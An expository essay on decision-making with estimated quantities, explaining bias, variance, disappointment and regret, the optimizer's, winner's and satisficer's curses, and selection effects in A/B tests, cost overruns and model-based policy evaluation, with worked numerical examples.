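# Planning on Estimates: How Errors in Estimated Risk, Value and Leverage Affect Decisions

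## What it means to plan on an estimate

Planning on estimates means choosing among options by estimating quantities that nobody can observe beforehand. A medical panel does this when it recommends a drug to patients whose predicted risk of cancer exceeds a threshold, and a bank does it when it lends based on a predicted chance of repayment. The estimates always contain some error, but the size of the error is a poor guide to the harm it does, because a badly wrong estimate can still lead to the best available choice and a nearly right one can lead to a worse choice.

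A driver going to the airport can take the motorway or the road through town. Her phone predicts 40 minutes by the motorway and 45 through town, so she takes the motorway. This is plug-in planning, which means treating estimates as the true figures and choosing the option that would be best if they were. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, study the method in medicine, where a clinician "acts as if the estimate is accurate". In operations research, the mathematics of scheduling, routing and stock-keeping, people call the same procedure "predict-then-optimize", though *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) also calls it the "naive plug-in approach".

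Calling the method "naive" is a little unfair, because it usefully lets one person make the prediction and another make the decision. Whoever builds the traffic model does not need to know whether the driver is catching a plane or visiting an aunt. Dominitz and Manski show that, in the two-treatment choices they study, this separation does not make decisions worse if the prediction model is correct and there is enough data. A researcher can publish the predicted probabilities, and a decision maker with different aims can apply their own cutoff and choose as well as someone who knew the true probabilities. But they add that correct models are rare. Of the kinds in common use, they think only flexible methods that assume little beyond smoothness can credibly be considered correct in general, and those methods become very imprecise when they include many patient characteristics.

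### The basic terms

The *true quantity* is the value, risk or effect that the planner cares about. It is usually an average over things nobody can foresee, so it differs from what ends up happening. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) defines the true value of an option as the expected value that a person would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. The business executive in its example has three months and $50,000, so she gets an *estimate*. An estimate is whatever the planner uses in place of the true quantity, such as a measurement, a trained model's output, a calibrated score or a considered judgement.

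On this definition, a lorry overturning ten minutes after the driver sets off is bad luck and not necessarily a fault in the prediction. It also follows that we can learn very little about an estimate from a single outcome. For example, a woman will most likely not develop breast cancer within five years whether her true risk is 1% or 2%.

*Estimator bias* concerns the method and not any one number. Fix an option, imagine estimating it again and again with fresh data, and take the average of the results. The bias is the gap between that average and the true quantity. *Variance* measures how widely the results scatter around their own average. With θ for the true quantity, θ̂ for the estimate and E for the average over repetitions:

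bias = E[θ̂] − θ

variance = E[(θ̂ − E[θ̂])²]

average squared error = bias² + variance

A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams heavy has bias but no variance, while one whose readings scatter evenly within 50 grams of the true weight has variance but no bias. Mean squared error is the sum of squared bias and variance, so statisticians often accept a little bias in exchange for a large cut in variance. Bias is defined for an option that somebody fixed before comparing it with others, so the definition does not account for choosing between options.

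The two remaining terms involve a choice. *Disappointment* is the estimate of the chosen option minus its true value. (Muehlhauser uses a similar measure, "postdecision surprise", which is the realised value minus the estimate, so a negative surprise is a disappointment. The realised value includes luck, but luck cancels out over many decisions.) *Regret*, which here doesn't refer to a feeling, is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one.

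For a planner who wants low costs instead of high value, *DFF* (2025), a paper on training prediction models for use in planning, gives regret as

regret = f(w\*(ĉ), c) − f(w\*(c), c)

Here c is the vector of true costs and ĉ the vector of estimated costs, and f gives the total cost of a plan. The plan w\*(ĉ) has the lowest total cost under the estimates, and w\*(c) has the lowest under the true costs. Both plans are evaluated at the true costs, so the estimates affect regret only through the choice of plan, and an error that doesn't change the plan adds nothing to regret.

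### One choice, two kinds of failure

Suppose option A is truly worth 100 and option B is truly worth 90. The table shows what happens to a planner who takes whichever option has the higher estimate.

| How the estimates go wrong | Estimate of A (true value 100) | Estimate of B (true value 90) | Choice | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method adds 20 to everything | 120 | 110 | A | 20 | 0 |
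| The method is unbiased but noisy | 95 | 98 | B | 8 | 10 |

The method that adds 20 to everything is less accurate here, with errors of 20 and 20 against 5 and 8 for the noisy method. Yet it leads the planner to the right option. She expected 120 and gets 100, which may wreck her budget, but she could not have done better by choosing B. The noisy method is unbiased and comes closer to the truth on both options, but she gets 10 less because it leads her to the wrong one.

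So estimator bias, disappointment and regret are separate gaps, and any one can be present without the others. If the noisy method had produced 85 for A and 90 for B, the planner would have taken B and received the 90 she expected. Her disappointment would have been zero, but her regret would still have been 10.

That last case matters in practice because planners tend to notice disappointment but not regret. A planner who chose B eventually learns roughly what B was worth, luck aside, but she doesn't learn what A would have been worth because she never runs it. An organisation that checks its forecasts against its results is measuring only disappointment, and it can find none while regularly passing over better options.

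The method is unbiased even though it overstated the chosen option by 8, because its errors average to zero for any fixed option. But B was chosen partly because its error happened to be positive. Whoever picks the highest of several noisy estimates should therefore expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this tendency in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

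Smith and Winkler's simulation also illustrates how much disappointment and regret can differ. When the options are all truly equal, the expected disappointment is 0.85 times the typical error in an estimate, and regret is zero whichever option the planner takes. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that a mistake in the simulation had made the expected disappointment too small wherever the options differed. The probabilities of choosing the best option, printed alongside, were correct.

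### Shared errors, option-specific errors and the wrong target

The overstatement of 20 did no damage to the choice because it applied to both options. Write each estimate as the true value plus a *shared error* s, the same for every option, plus an *option-specific error* e. Then A looks better than B when

A's true value + s + e(A) > B's true value + s + e(B)

and s drops out of the comparison. If the driver's phone assumes dry roads on a wet day and takes ten minutes off both routes, she still picks the faster one. If the phone misses roadworks on the motorway, the error touches one route only and may send her the wrong way.

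Whether an error is shared depends on the list of options. Suppose the driver could also take a train that reliably takes 48 minutes. On the wet day the motorway takes 50 minutes but her phone shows 40, while the train's timetable is unaffected by rain. The ten-minute error was harmless when she was choosing between two roads, but now it leads her to drive when the train would be quicker. Doing nothing is often an option like the train, because the planner knows its value fairly well and it is unaffected by whatever inflates the estimates for all the active proposals.

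More data can reduce random noise in measuring the right quantity, but it can't correct the error that comes from measuring a different quantity that merely correlates with the right one. The main example in *The Amenability Framework* (Fernández-Loría and Loría, 2025) is advertising. A firm with a limited budget wants to show an advert to the customers whom the advert will influence most, so it needs to estimate how much the advert changes each customer's chance of buying. An experiment can estimate that change, but the signal is weak because a campaign may influence only 200 or 300 people in every 100,000. Many firms therefore rank customers by something easier to predict, such as their chance of buying at all, or use an advert's effect on website visits in place of its effect on purchases.

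Given enough data, an estimate of a customer's chance of buying becomes very precise, but it still doesn't measure the effect of the advert. A customer who is certain to buy anyway gets the highest score, even though the advert has no effect on whether she buys. For the same reason, an estimate can only be called unbiased with respect to a particular quantity, since an unbiased estimate of visits will generally be a biased estimate of sales.

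A precise measure of the wrong thing can be more useful than a noisy measure of the right thing. If interest in the product drives both the chance of buying and the response to the advert, ranking people by one will roughly rank them by the other. On advertising data, Fernández-Loría and Loría found that purchase predictions could rank customers by the advert's effect better than direct estimates of that effect, because the bias in the predictions sometimes offset the damage from noise. Their result applies to products few people buy, where even the most likely customers are unlikely to buy. It would be risky to assume the same in a field where nobody can check the ranking against an experiment.

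A planner may also aim at the right quantity but use a model of the wrong shape, such as a straight line fitted to a risk that rises and then falls with age. Dominitz and Manski point out that the estimates then converge to wrong numbers however large the sample grows, and that these numbers depend on the fitting method.

### Three uses of an estimate

The accuracy a planner needs depends on how she uses the estimate. *Causal Scoring* (Fernández-Loría and Loría, 2022) separates three tasks that people tend to lump together: ranking effects, classifying them as above or below a threshold, and estimating their size. The same division works for planning in general.

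When a planner uses estimates to *order options*, only the ranking has to be right, so an error that shifts every estimate by the same amount does no harm. A foundation that can fund one of five programmes will choose as well with scores of 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1 as with the true values, provided the order is the same.

When she *tests an option against a limit*, the estimate has to be on the same side of the limit as the true value. Dominitz and Manski cite an American oncology guideline that recommends considering a preventive drug when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 0.0166. If a woman's true risk is 0.02, a prediction of 0.03 doesn't change the recommendation, because both numbers are above the limit. A prediction of 0.015 for a true risk of 0.018 is much closer, but it wrongly puts her below the limit. Shared error matters here, because a model that overstates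 everyone's risk by half keeps the patients in the correct order but still leads to too many of them being considered for the drug.

*Causal Scoring* proves that a score that ranks cases correctly can in principle be used for any such test, because some cutoff on the score will always match the limit on the true quantity. That cutoff is easy to find if the rule is "treat the thousand who would benefit most", but it is not obvious if the rule is "make the offer wherever it raises the chance of a purchase by at least 1%" and the score is on some other scale.

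The third use is *setting the size of a commitment*, such as how high to build a flood wall, how much insurance to buy, or what share of a budget to move. This use requires the magnitude to be right. An estimate that is a third too high may not change how flood defences rank or whether the best one meets the cost limit, but it will still lead the city to build more than it needs. One project may involve all three uses, so the same estimate can be good enough at one stage and not at the next.

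### Two meanings of leverage

Investors are particularly exposed when they decide how much to invest, because they can commit more money than they have. *Financial leverage* is the size of an investment position relative to the investor's own capital. An investor who has 100,000 of her own, borrows another 200,000 and invests it all has a financial leverage of 3.

People who work on large social risks use "leverage" in a different sense. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when to spend resources on making advanced AI go well, uses it for the expected impact of a given strategy if a scenario comes about, and separates this from the scenario's probability. The planner needs both. If a scenario has a 20% probability and a given effort would achieve 10 units of good in it, the scenario adds 2 units to the effort's expected value. A scenario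 with a 60% probability in which the effort would achieve 2 units adds only 1.2, although it is three times as likely.

An investor chooses financial leverage based on estimated returns and risks, whereas leverage in Forethought's sense is a true quantity that the planner can only estimate. From here on, the investor's ratio is called "financial leverage", and "leverage" alone means the expected effect of a given effort if a given scenario or problem is the one that matters.

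## Why the best-looking option disappoints even when every estimate is unbiased

Smith and Winkler open their paper with an executive whose analysts recommend an innovative investment. When she followed their recommendations in the past, the results were somewhat below the forecasts, although the analysis always seemed fair. She wonders whether to be sceptical this time. She should be, even if she trusts her analysts, because choosing the option with the highest estimate is enough to produce this pattern.

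### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimate of each option is its true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation (the typical size of an error) of one. Because the errors average zero, every estimate is unbiased. The executive chooses the option with the highest estimate.

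Each estimate has an even chance of falling below zero, so all three fall below zero only one time in eight. In the other seven cases she expects a profit. The highest estimate averages 0.85 and she gets zero, hence the expected disappointment of 0.85 in the previous section. The errors still average zero across all three options because the estimates for the two she turned down average −0.42 each, but nobody checks the forecasts for rejected projects.

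Her regret is zero, but her disappointment can mislead her about how much the analysis was worth. Smith and Winkler define the "value added" by an analysis as the estimated value of the recommended option minus the estimated value of the default, the option the organisation would have taken without the analysis. If the default is one of the three options, the analysis will appear to add 0.85 on average, even though there was nothing to gain.

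The 0.85 comes from a standard calculation. The highest of n estimates is below some number x only if all n of them are. With independent errors the probability of that is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. With φ for the bell curve itself, the average of the highest estimate is

E[highest of n] = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

The table gives the expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error, when all the options are equally good. For two options it is 1/√π, or about 0.56.

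| Number of options | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The expected disappointment grows slowly as options are added, because very large errors are rare in a normal distribution. Going from 10 options to 100 adds about one standard deviation, and the next 900 add less. So better estimates reduce disappointment more than a shorter list does. Cutting the list from 100 options to 10 reduces the disappointment by 39%, while halving the errors reduces it by 50%, although halving them usually takes four times as much data.

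The result doesn't depend on the options being equal or on the shape of the bell curve. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that with unbiased estimates the average surprise is never a pleasant one. The reasoning is easiest to follow if we split the disappointment into three parts, where "best" means the option with the highest true value:

disappointment = (estimate of chosen − estimate of best) + (estimate of best − true value of best) + (true value of best − true value of chosen)

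The first part can't be negative, because the planner chose the highest estimate. The second averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and which option is truly best doesn't depend on the errors. The third is regret, which also can't be negative. So average disappointment is zero only if the truly best option always gets the highest estimate, ties aside, and average regret can never exceed average disappointment.

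### Gaps between options, correlation and unequal errors

When one option is clearly better than the others, it tends to win on merit and less on luck. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values lie an equal distance apart, with errors of standard deviation one as before. These are the figures from their 2007 correction:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
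|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction matters to anyone who uses the original article, which gives 0.22 for a gap of 1 and 0.05 for a gap of 2. By those figures the problem nearly vanishes once the options differ by about two standard deviations, but by the corrected figures it fades much more slowly. Even a planner who finds the best option nine times in ten should expect some disappointment, because when the best option loses, its value has usually been underestimated.

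Correlation can either increase or reduce the expected disappointment. Smith and Winkler found that positively correlated errors reduce it, which fits the earlier point that a shared error drops out of the comparison. If the options are equally good and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), the expected disappointment is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With three options and a correlation of 0.75, it falls from 0.85 to 0.42.

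Correlation among the options' true values increases the expected disappointment, because the options are then closer in value and errors more often determine which one looks best. Suppose the true values and the errors have the same standard deviation. With three options, the expected disappointment is 0.60 standard deviations if the true values are unrelated and 0.81 if their correlation is 0.9. An engineer comparing three versions of one bridge design may face correlated values and correlated errors together, since the versions are probably of similar merit and the flaws in her cost model probably affect all three estimates similarly.

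Real estimates also differ in reliability. Suppose two options are equally good, but the error in one estimate has a standard deviation of 1 and the error in the other has a standard deviation of 3. Each option has the higher estimate half the time. When the precise estimate is higher, it is too high by 0.25 on average, and when the noisy one is higher, it is too high by 2.27. Subtracting the same amount from every winning estimate therefore overcorrects the precise ones and undercorrects the noisy ones, which is why the usual remedy, shrinkage, adjusts each estimate according to its reliability.

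### From oil leases to decision analysis

Oil companies ran into the problem in the Gulf of Mexico, where the American government sold drilling rights by sealed bid. In one sale Atlantic Richfield (Arco) won everything it bid on, which strained its budget for a couple of years. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell had the job of preventing a repeat. They published their explanation in 1971 in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*, which AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved* credits with the first use of the term "winner's curse".

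Capen, Clapp and Campbell pointed out that, excluding the years before 1950, when land was cheap, the Gulf of Mexico had returned less to the oil industry than a credit union would have. They argued that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose those it has undervalued, so its estimates can be right on average across all the tracts it bids on but too high for the ones it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* later modeled this hypothesis formally and found that it holds much more generally. The early leases did earn very low returns, but this is weak evidence for the explanation, since optimism about the geology would also have produced them.

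K. C. Brown applied similar reasoning to a single firm in 1974, in a two-page note on the "apparent bias" of revenue estimates for capital projects. A firm goes ahead with projects that have high estimates, so its later comparisons of forecasts with results cover only projects selected in this way. Harrison and March brought the idea into the study of organisations in 1984 with *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*. Smith and Winkler credit both works, and their paper gave the effect a general treatment.

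Many people, including statisticians and technology companies, call all of this the "winner's curse". The mathematics is much the same, but an auction differs from a single planner's choice in ways that affect who loses money. In auctions like those for oil leases, many bidders estimate the value of one object and each sees only her own estimate, whereas a planner has estimates of many objects and sees them all. The object is worth about the same to every bidder, so such an auction resembles the three options of equal value, where selection has its largest effect.

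In an auction, the price paid also depends on the estimate. Thaler (1988) describes a classroom demonstration in which a teacher auctions a jar of coins. The average bid is usually well below the value of the coins, because people are cautious, but the winning bid exceeds it. The winner loses money and would have done better to bid less or stay out. By contrast, the executive with three worthless options pays the same whatever her forecasts were. Overestimating therefore gives the bidder a direct reason for regret, while the executive may only be disappointed.

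The encyclopedia article *Winner's Curse* explains that the winner of such an auction holds one of the highest estimates, so to protect herself, the bidder should work out what the object is worth on the assumption that her rivals' estimates are lower than hers. The more rivals she has, the more she should lower her bid. The executive has no rivals, but she can similarly adjust for the number of options she compared.

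### Measuring disappointment in the field

Smith and Winkler think the curse is common in practice but acknowledge that it is hard to demonstrate with real data. A project may fall short because its forecast was biased or because it was unlucky. To isolate the effect of selection, we need a second estimate of the same quantity that wasn't used to make the choice.

Technology companies test changes to their products by showing each change to a random group of users (an A/B test), and launch the changes that do well. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works at Meta, where teams also add up the measured effects of their launches to help decide where to invest. Each measured effect is unbiased before anyone decides what to launch, but not once we look only at the effects that passed a threshold.

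The overstatement is larger when the true effect is small relative to the noise. Suppose a company launches a change when its measured effect exceeds 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the measurement error. A change with a true effect of 1 standard error usually fails this test, but when it passes, its measured effect averages 2.49 standard errors, about two and a half times the true effect. A change with a true effect of 4 standard errors nearly always passes, and its measured effect averages 4.05 standard errors. The risk is therefore greatest for companies that look for small improvements with tests that can barely detect them.

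Adding up the estimates from many launches doesn't cancel out their errors. In the model of launch decisions in the Amazon paper *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, a company is more likely to launch a feature when its estimate is too high, so the errors in the total are mostly in the same direction. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) shows that the bias disappears as the number of users in each experiment grows, but not as the number of experiments grows. More experiments of the same size only make the biased estimate more precise.

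A company can check the total by keeping a small group of users on the old version of the product for some months and comparing them with everyone else. If the difference is smaller than the summed gains, selection isn't the only possible cause. Eppo, which sells software for running experiments, lists others, such as features that interfere with each other and novelty that wears off.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, avoided this difficulty by randomly splitting the data from each of 1,026 experiments into two halves. They used only the first half to select experiments whose effect on user engagement was statistically significant at the 10% level, and 168 passed. About 103 would have passed by chance if none of the changes had had any effect. The second half gives an unbiased measurement of the effects in those 168 experiments. Both halves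 cover the same experiments over the same period, so if the effects are systematically larger in the first half, selection is the only plausible reason.

JOBSTART, an American trial of job training for high-school dropouts, ran at 13 sites. The effects on earnings were small and statistically insignificant at 12 sites and large at the other. Even if all 13 programmes had been equally good, we would expect the highest estimate to be about 1.7 standard errors too high, provided the sites were of similar size. Later attempts to reproduce the successful programme elsewhere did not achieve comparable gains. Selecting the site with the highest estimate probably explains part of the shortfall, though the copies also operated in different places with different employers.

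### Cost overruns: selection or deception?

Construction projects offer far more data, but researchers disagree about what the data mean. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the estimate in almost nine out of ten projects, and the average overrun across the whole sample was 28%. They argued that honest estimates should err both too high and too low, and should improve as forecasters learn. Instead, they found mostly underestimates and no improvement over 70 years. They concluded that promoters had deliberately understated costs to get their projects approved.

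Lopsided errors do not prove that forecasts were biased, because the sample contains only projects that somebody decided to build. Eliasson and Fosgerau made this objection in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* (2013), showing that even honest, unbiased forecasts would produce overruns if low cost estimates help a project get approved. A lack of improvement over time does not rule out selection either, since the effect lasts as long as the estimates stay noisy. In product development, the INFORMS talk *The Optimizer's and Winner's Curses* notes that executives may likewise blame their evaluators for optimism that would arise even if the evaluations were unbiased.

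Selection can explain an overrun of 28% only if the estimates are noisy enough. Suppose an authority picks the cheapest-looking of three designs with the same true cost. For the chosen design to run 28% over its estimate, the typical error would have to be about 26% of the true cost. With ten designs, an error of 14% would be enough. Errors of that size are believable for early estimates of large projects. But authorities seldom choose on cost alone among equally expensive designs, and any real difference between the designs weakens the effect.

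So selection can account for part of the overruns, possibly a large part, even if nobody lied, though it doesn't rule out lying. Projects that the government would have built whatever the estimate can help separate selection from bias. Selection can't cause overruns on those projects, so large overruns on them would point to bias in the forecasts, though that bias could be either sincere optimism or deceit.

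### When the same model chooses and evaluates

An organisation may also use a model to make thousands of small choices at once, such as which discount to offer each customer. Averaging over these choices doesn't remove the overstatement. In a blog post, Gelman (2026) recalls a 2007 paper that he wrote with Rogard and Lu, independently of Smith and Winkler. The paper is about a planner who may face any of many situations and has two options in each. If she always picks the option with the higher estimate and then averages those estimates, she overstates the value of the whole plan. When the two options are equally good, the expected overstatement in each situation is 0.56 standard deviations of the estimation error, so the average across situations is also 0.56.

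*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines how researchers report the benefits of such plans. Nobody observes what a customer would have done with a different discount, so researchers often fill the gap with a model's prediction, a practice called model-based evaluation. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of *Management Science* and identified 55 papers that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 relied on model-based evaluation, and 35 used the same model to choose the decisions and to evaluate them. Only nine reported a confidence interval for the gain, and none of those intervals accounted for the optimisation.

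To find out how large the resulting error could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated the placement of refugees in American towns. Bansak and colleagues (2018) and Ahani and colleagues (2021) had proposed assigning each refugee to a place where a model predicted a good chance of employment, and had reported employment gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation had 43 locations, 33,000 past refugees to learn from and 1,000 new ones to place. Half of a refugee's chance of finding work depended on the person and half on the location, and how well the two suited each other made no difference. Every location filled up, so moving people around changed who found work but not how many did. The true gain from any assignment was therefore zero, as it was for the three worthless options.

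The method of Bansak and colleagues produced estimated gains of around 60% on these data. It uses boosted trees, a type of model that combines many small decision trees. Two other types of model also produced gains that didn't exist, though smaller ones. Bastani and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of models, because the order changed when they altered the simulation. They also don't claim that the real placement schemes fail. But because this method can produce an estimated gain of 60% when a scheme achieves nothing, we can't tell from the published figures whether the real schemes work.

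Researchers commonly defend model-based evaluations by pointing out that the model predicts well on new data, that past assignments were random, or that they used one half of the data to choose and the other half to evaluate. Splitting the data removes the optimizer's curse if the estimates are unbiased, because the errors in the second half are independent of the choice. But a model can predict well on average and still be wrong about particular options in the same direction every time.

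Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example. The effect of a treatment rises steadily with the dose until the dose reaches 0.9, and then falls to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst fits a straight line from the origin to data covering all doses evenly. The line fits well over most of the range, so she recommends the maximum dose and predicts that it will produce 95% of the best achievable effect, although its true effect is zero. A second sample, however large, would lead her to the same prediction.

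The model in that example has the wrong shape, but a model of the right shape can go wrong too. Suppose that nearly all past refugees went to town B, and that those with more education found work more often. It is then hard to tell from the data whether education helps everywhere or only in B. Regularisation, a technique that stabilises a model by keeping its coefficients small, attributes part of the effect to each explanation. Predictions for the people in B remain accurate, but the model overstates how much an educated refugee gains from being in B rather than A. A fresh sample would lead to the same split, so an estimate from the second half of the data again repeats the error.

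Unbiased noise is enough to produce Smith and Winkler's result, but in these examples the model has a stable bias. That bias does little harm until an optimiser searches for the highest prediction, which is often where the model had the least data to learn from. The danger is greatest with a moderate amount of data, enough for the model to pass the usual checks but too little to test a new plan reliably without the model. One such test counts only the refugees whom the old system sent where the new plan would have sent them, and weights them according to how likely that placement was. In the simulation this test was unbiased, but with 43 locations so few refugees qualified that its results were too noisy to rule out the 60%. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, Bansak and colleagues began to evaluate their own scheme without relying on the model, and their preliminary results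 appear promising.

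## When an error changes the plan, and what that costs

The false 60% gain in the refugee simulation caused disappointment but no regret. A planner has regret only when an error changes her plan for the worse. How often that happens and how large the regret is depend on whether she uses the estimate to rank options, test them against a limit or decide how much to commit.

### Ranking options

Suppose option A is truly better than option B by an amount D. Since shared errors drop out, the planner picks B only when the option-specific errors favour B by more than D, and she then loses D:

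regret = D if e(B) − e(A) > D, and otherwise 0

So she never loses more than the difference between the two errors. The same limit applies however many options she has. If every estimate is within 5 points of the truth, picking the highest loses her at most 10 points.

Usually she doesn't know the largest possible error, only the typical one. Suppose the two errors are independent and normal, each with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of s√2, because the variances of independent errors add up. This gives

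probability of the wrong choice = Φ(−D / (s√2))

expected regret = D × Φ(−D / (s√2))

| True gap D, in multiples of s | Chance of the wrong choice | Expected regret, in multiples of s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.01 |

When two options are nearly equal in value, the planner picks the wrong one almost half the time but loses very little. As the gap between them widens, a wrong choice loses more but becomes less likely, and she almost never makes one when the gap is large. Expected regret peaks at about 0.24 times the typical error in her estimates, when the gap is slightly larger than that error. She can use this peak as an upper limit without knowing the gap. If her estimates are typically off by £10,000, choosing between two options on the estimates alone costs her at most £2,400 on average.

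The formula also shows when better estimates are worth getting. If the gap is equal to s, halving the errors cuts expected regret by two thirds, from 0.24 to 0.08 times the original s. If the gap is only a tenth of s, halving the errors cuts expected regret by about 6%, and that regret was already tiny. So a committee that can't decide between two candidates after a long discussion may gain little from another round of interviews, unless it has reason to think that one candidate is much better despite the disagreement.

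### When some estimates are less reliable than others

So far, the option with the higher estimate has been the better choice, even though that estimate was probably too high. If the planner knows nothing else about the options and all the estimates are equally reliable, she can't expect to do better by picking an option with a lower estimate. But Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, showed that when some estimates are much noisier than others, the option with the highest score can be worse, on average, than options with lower scores.

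In *A normative theory of luck*, Liu and Tsay (2023) model performance as depending on merit and on how strongly early luck reinforces itself. Merit varies less between people in the model than the strength of this reinforcement does, so the top performers tend to be those whose luck snowballed, and people just below the top have the highest expected merit. Their example comes from an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American singles charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to get no higher than about 40 to 45 on average, while acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted next single.

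Ordinary measurement error can have the same effect. Suppose a foundation receives proposals whose true values average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. It scores half of them with a careful method, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and half with a crude method, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. Both methods are unbiased, and all the distributions are normal. If the foundation loses track of which method it used for which proposal, the scores have the following meaning:

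| Score | Chance that it came from the careful method | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.43 |

A proposal with a score of 2 is worth more on average than one with a score of 4, because the careful method almost never produces a 4. This reversal happens only when the two methods differ greatly in reliability. If the crude method's errors had a standard deviation of 1, a higher-scoring proposal would still be better on average, though by less than the scores suggest.

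If the foundation does know which method it used for each proposal, it can work out that a proposal scored 2 by the careful method is worth 1.6 on average, and one scored 4 by the crude method only 0.4. If it still funds the proposal with the higher score, it loses 1.2 on average, which shrinkage would avoid.

*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens) shows that when performance is simply skill plus noise, the average skill of those who survive selection can rise at first and then fall as selection gets stricter.

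### Testing options against a limit

Shared errors do matter when estimates are compared with a fixed limit. If a ministry's model understates the cost of every project by 20%, a project that will cost as much as 125 million will appear to meet a limit of 100 million.

Unbiased estimates also cause mistakes when projects must meet a cost limit, because a project is more likely to pass if its cost has been underestimated. Suppose a project truly costs 105 million, the limit is 100 million and the estimate has a standard deviation of 10 million. The project passes 31% of the time, and its estimate then averages about 94 million. On average, the ministry believes the project it has passed is about 6 million under the limit when it is 5 million over.

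*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks 2013) gave this effect its name. Satisficing means taking a good enough option without looking for the best one. Marks defines the curse as the systematic overvaluation that results from choosing an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. He considers it more general than the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse, since it can occur without rival bidders or a comparison between options. A ministry that considers one project a year and compares it with nothing else can still systematically overvalue the projects it approves.

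How much a wrong verdict costs depends on what the limit represents. In many cases it marks the point where accepting and rejecting are equally good. A preventive drug, for example, has side effects that are worth accepting only if the patient's risk of cancer is high enough. If the benefit is b times her risk r and the harm from side effects is h, the drug is worth taking when r exceeds t = h/b. Putting her on the wrong side of the limit then has a cost of

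regret = b × |r − t|

The oncology guideline that Dominitz and Manski cite sets the limit at a five-year risk of 0.0166. If we treat that limit as the break-even point, a woman with a true risk of 0.018 who misses out on the drug loses very little. A woman with a true risk of 0.03 loses nearly ten times as much, but only a much larger error would put her below the limit. This is the ranking problem with only one of the two quantities uncertain. The chance of a wrong verdict is Φ(−D/s), where D is the distance from the limit, and expected regret peaks at 0.17s.

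In the preprint *Filtered ANN as a Phase Transition*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) measured this pattern in search software. Suppose a shopper wants the ten shoes under $100 that are most similar to a photo. The software can first collect all the shoes under $100 and search among those, or it can search the whole catalogue and discard everything else. The first method is better if few items in the catalogue are shoes under $100, and the second is better if many are, so the software has to estimate their share and switch methods at some crossover point. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru defined regret as the extra share of the ten correct items that the search misses by using the worse method.

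Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found regret almost entirely around the crossover, where it was about 290 times as high as elsewhere. The average loss was 0.0005 away from the crossover, but choosing the wrong method near it could lose up to 0.35, or three to four of the ten items. For an error of a given size, regret rose with distance from the crossover, then dropped to zero once the error was too small to change the choice of method. They acknowledge that part of this pattern follows by definition from using a crossover.

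Their experiments also covered errors in the software's crossover itself. When it was off by 20% to 40%, the worst losses were between 0.13 and 0.34, even with the exact matching share. In medicine, the equivalent would be a guideline whose risk limit is based on a wrong estimate of how harmful the side effects are. Better risk predictions would not help the patients whose risk lies between that limit and the correct one.

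With other limits, a small overrun may do as much damage as a large one, as when a lorry is too heavy for a bridge, so even small errors close to the limit can cause large losses. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, draw a similar distinction for budgets. When an overrun does about the same harm whatever its size, they recommend limiting how often overruns happen. When the harm grows with the overrun, as when a patient accumulates too much of a toxic treatment, they recommend limiting the average size of the worst overruns.

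### How large an understatement a cautious rule can absorb

Kim and Jang studied plans for a series of interventions under a total budget, such as treating a patient over a hospital stay or overhauling engines within a fixed number of crew-hours. The plug-in rule picks the plan with the best estimated outcome among those estimated to stay within the budget on average. They compared it with a chance constraint, which allows only plans whose estimated probability of exceeding the budget is below a chosen level, 20% in their main comparison.

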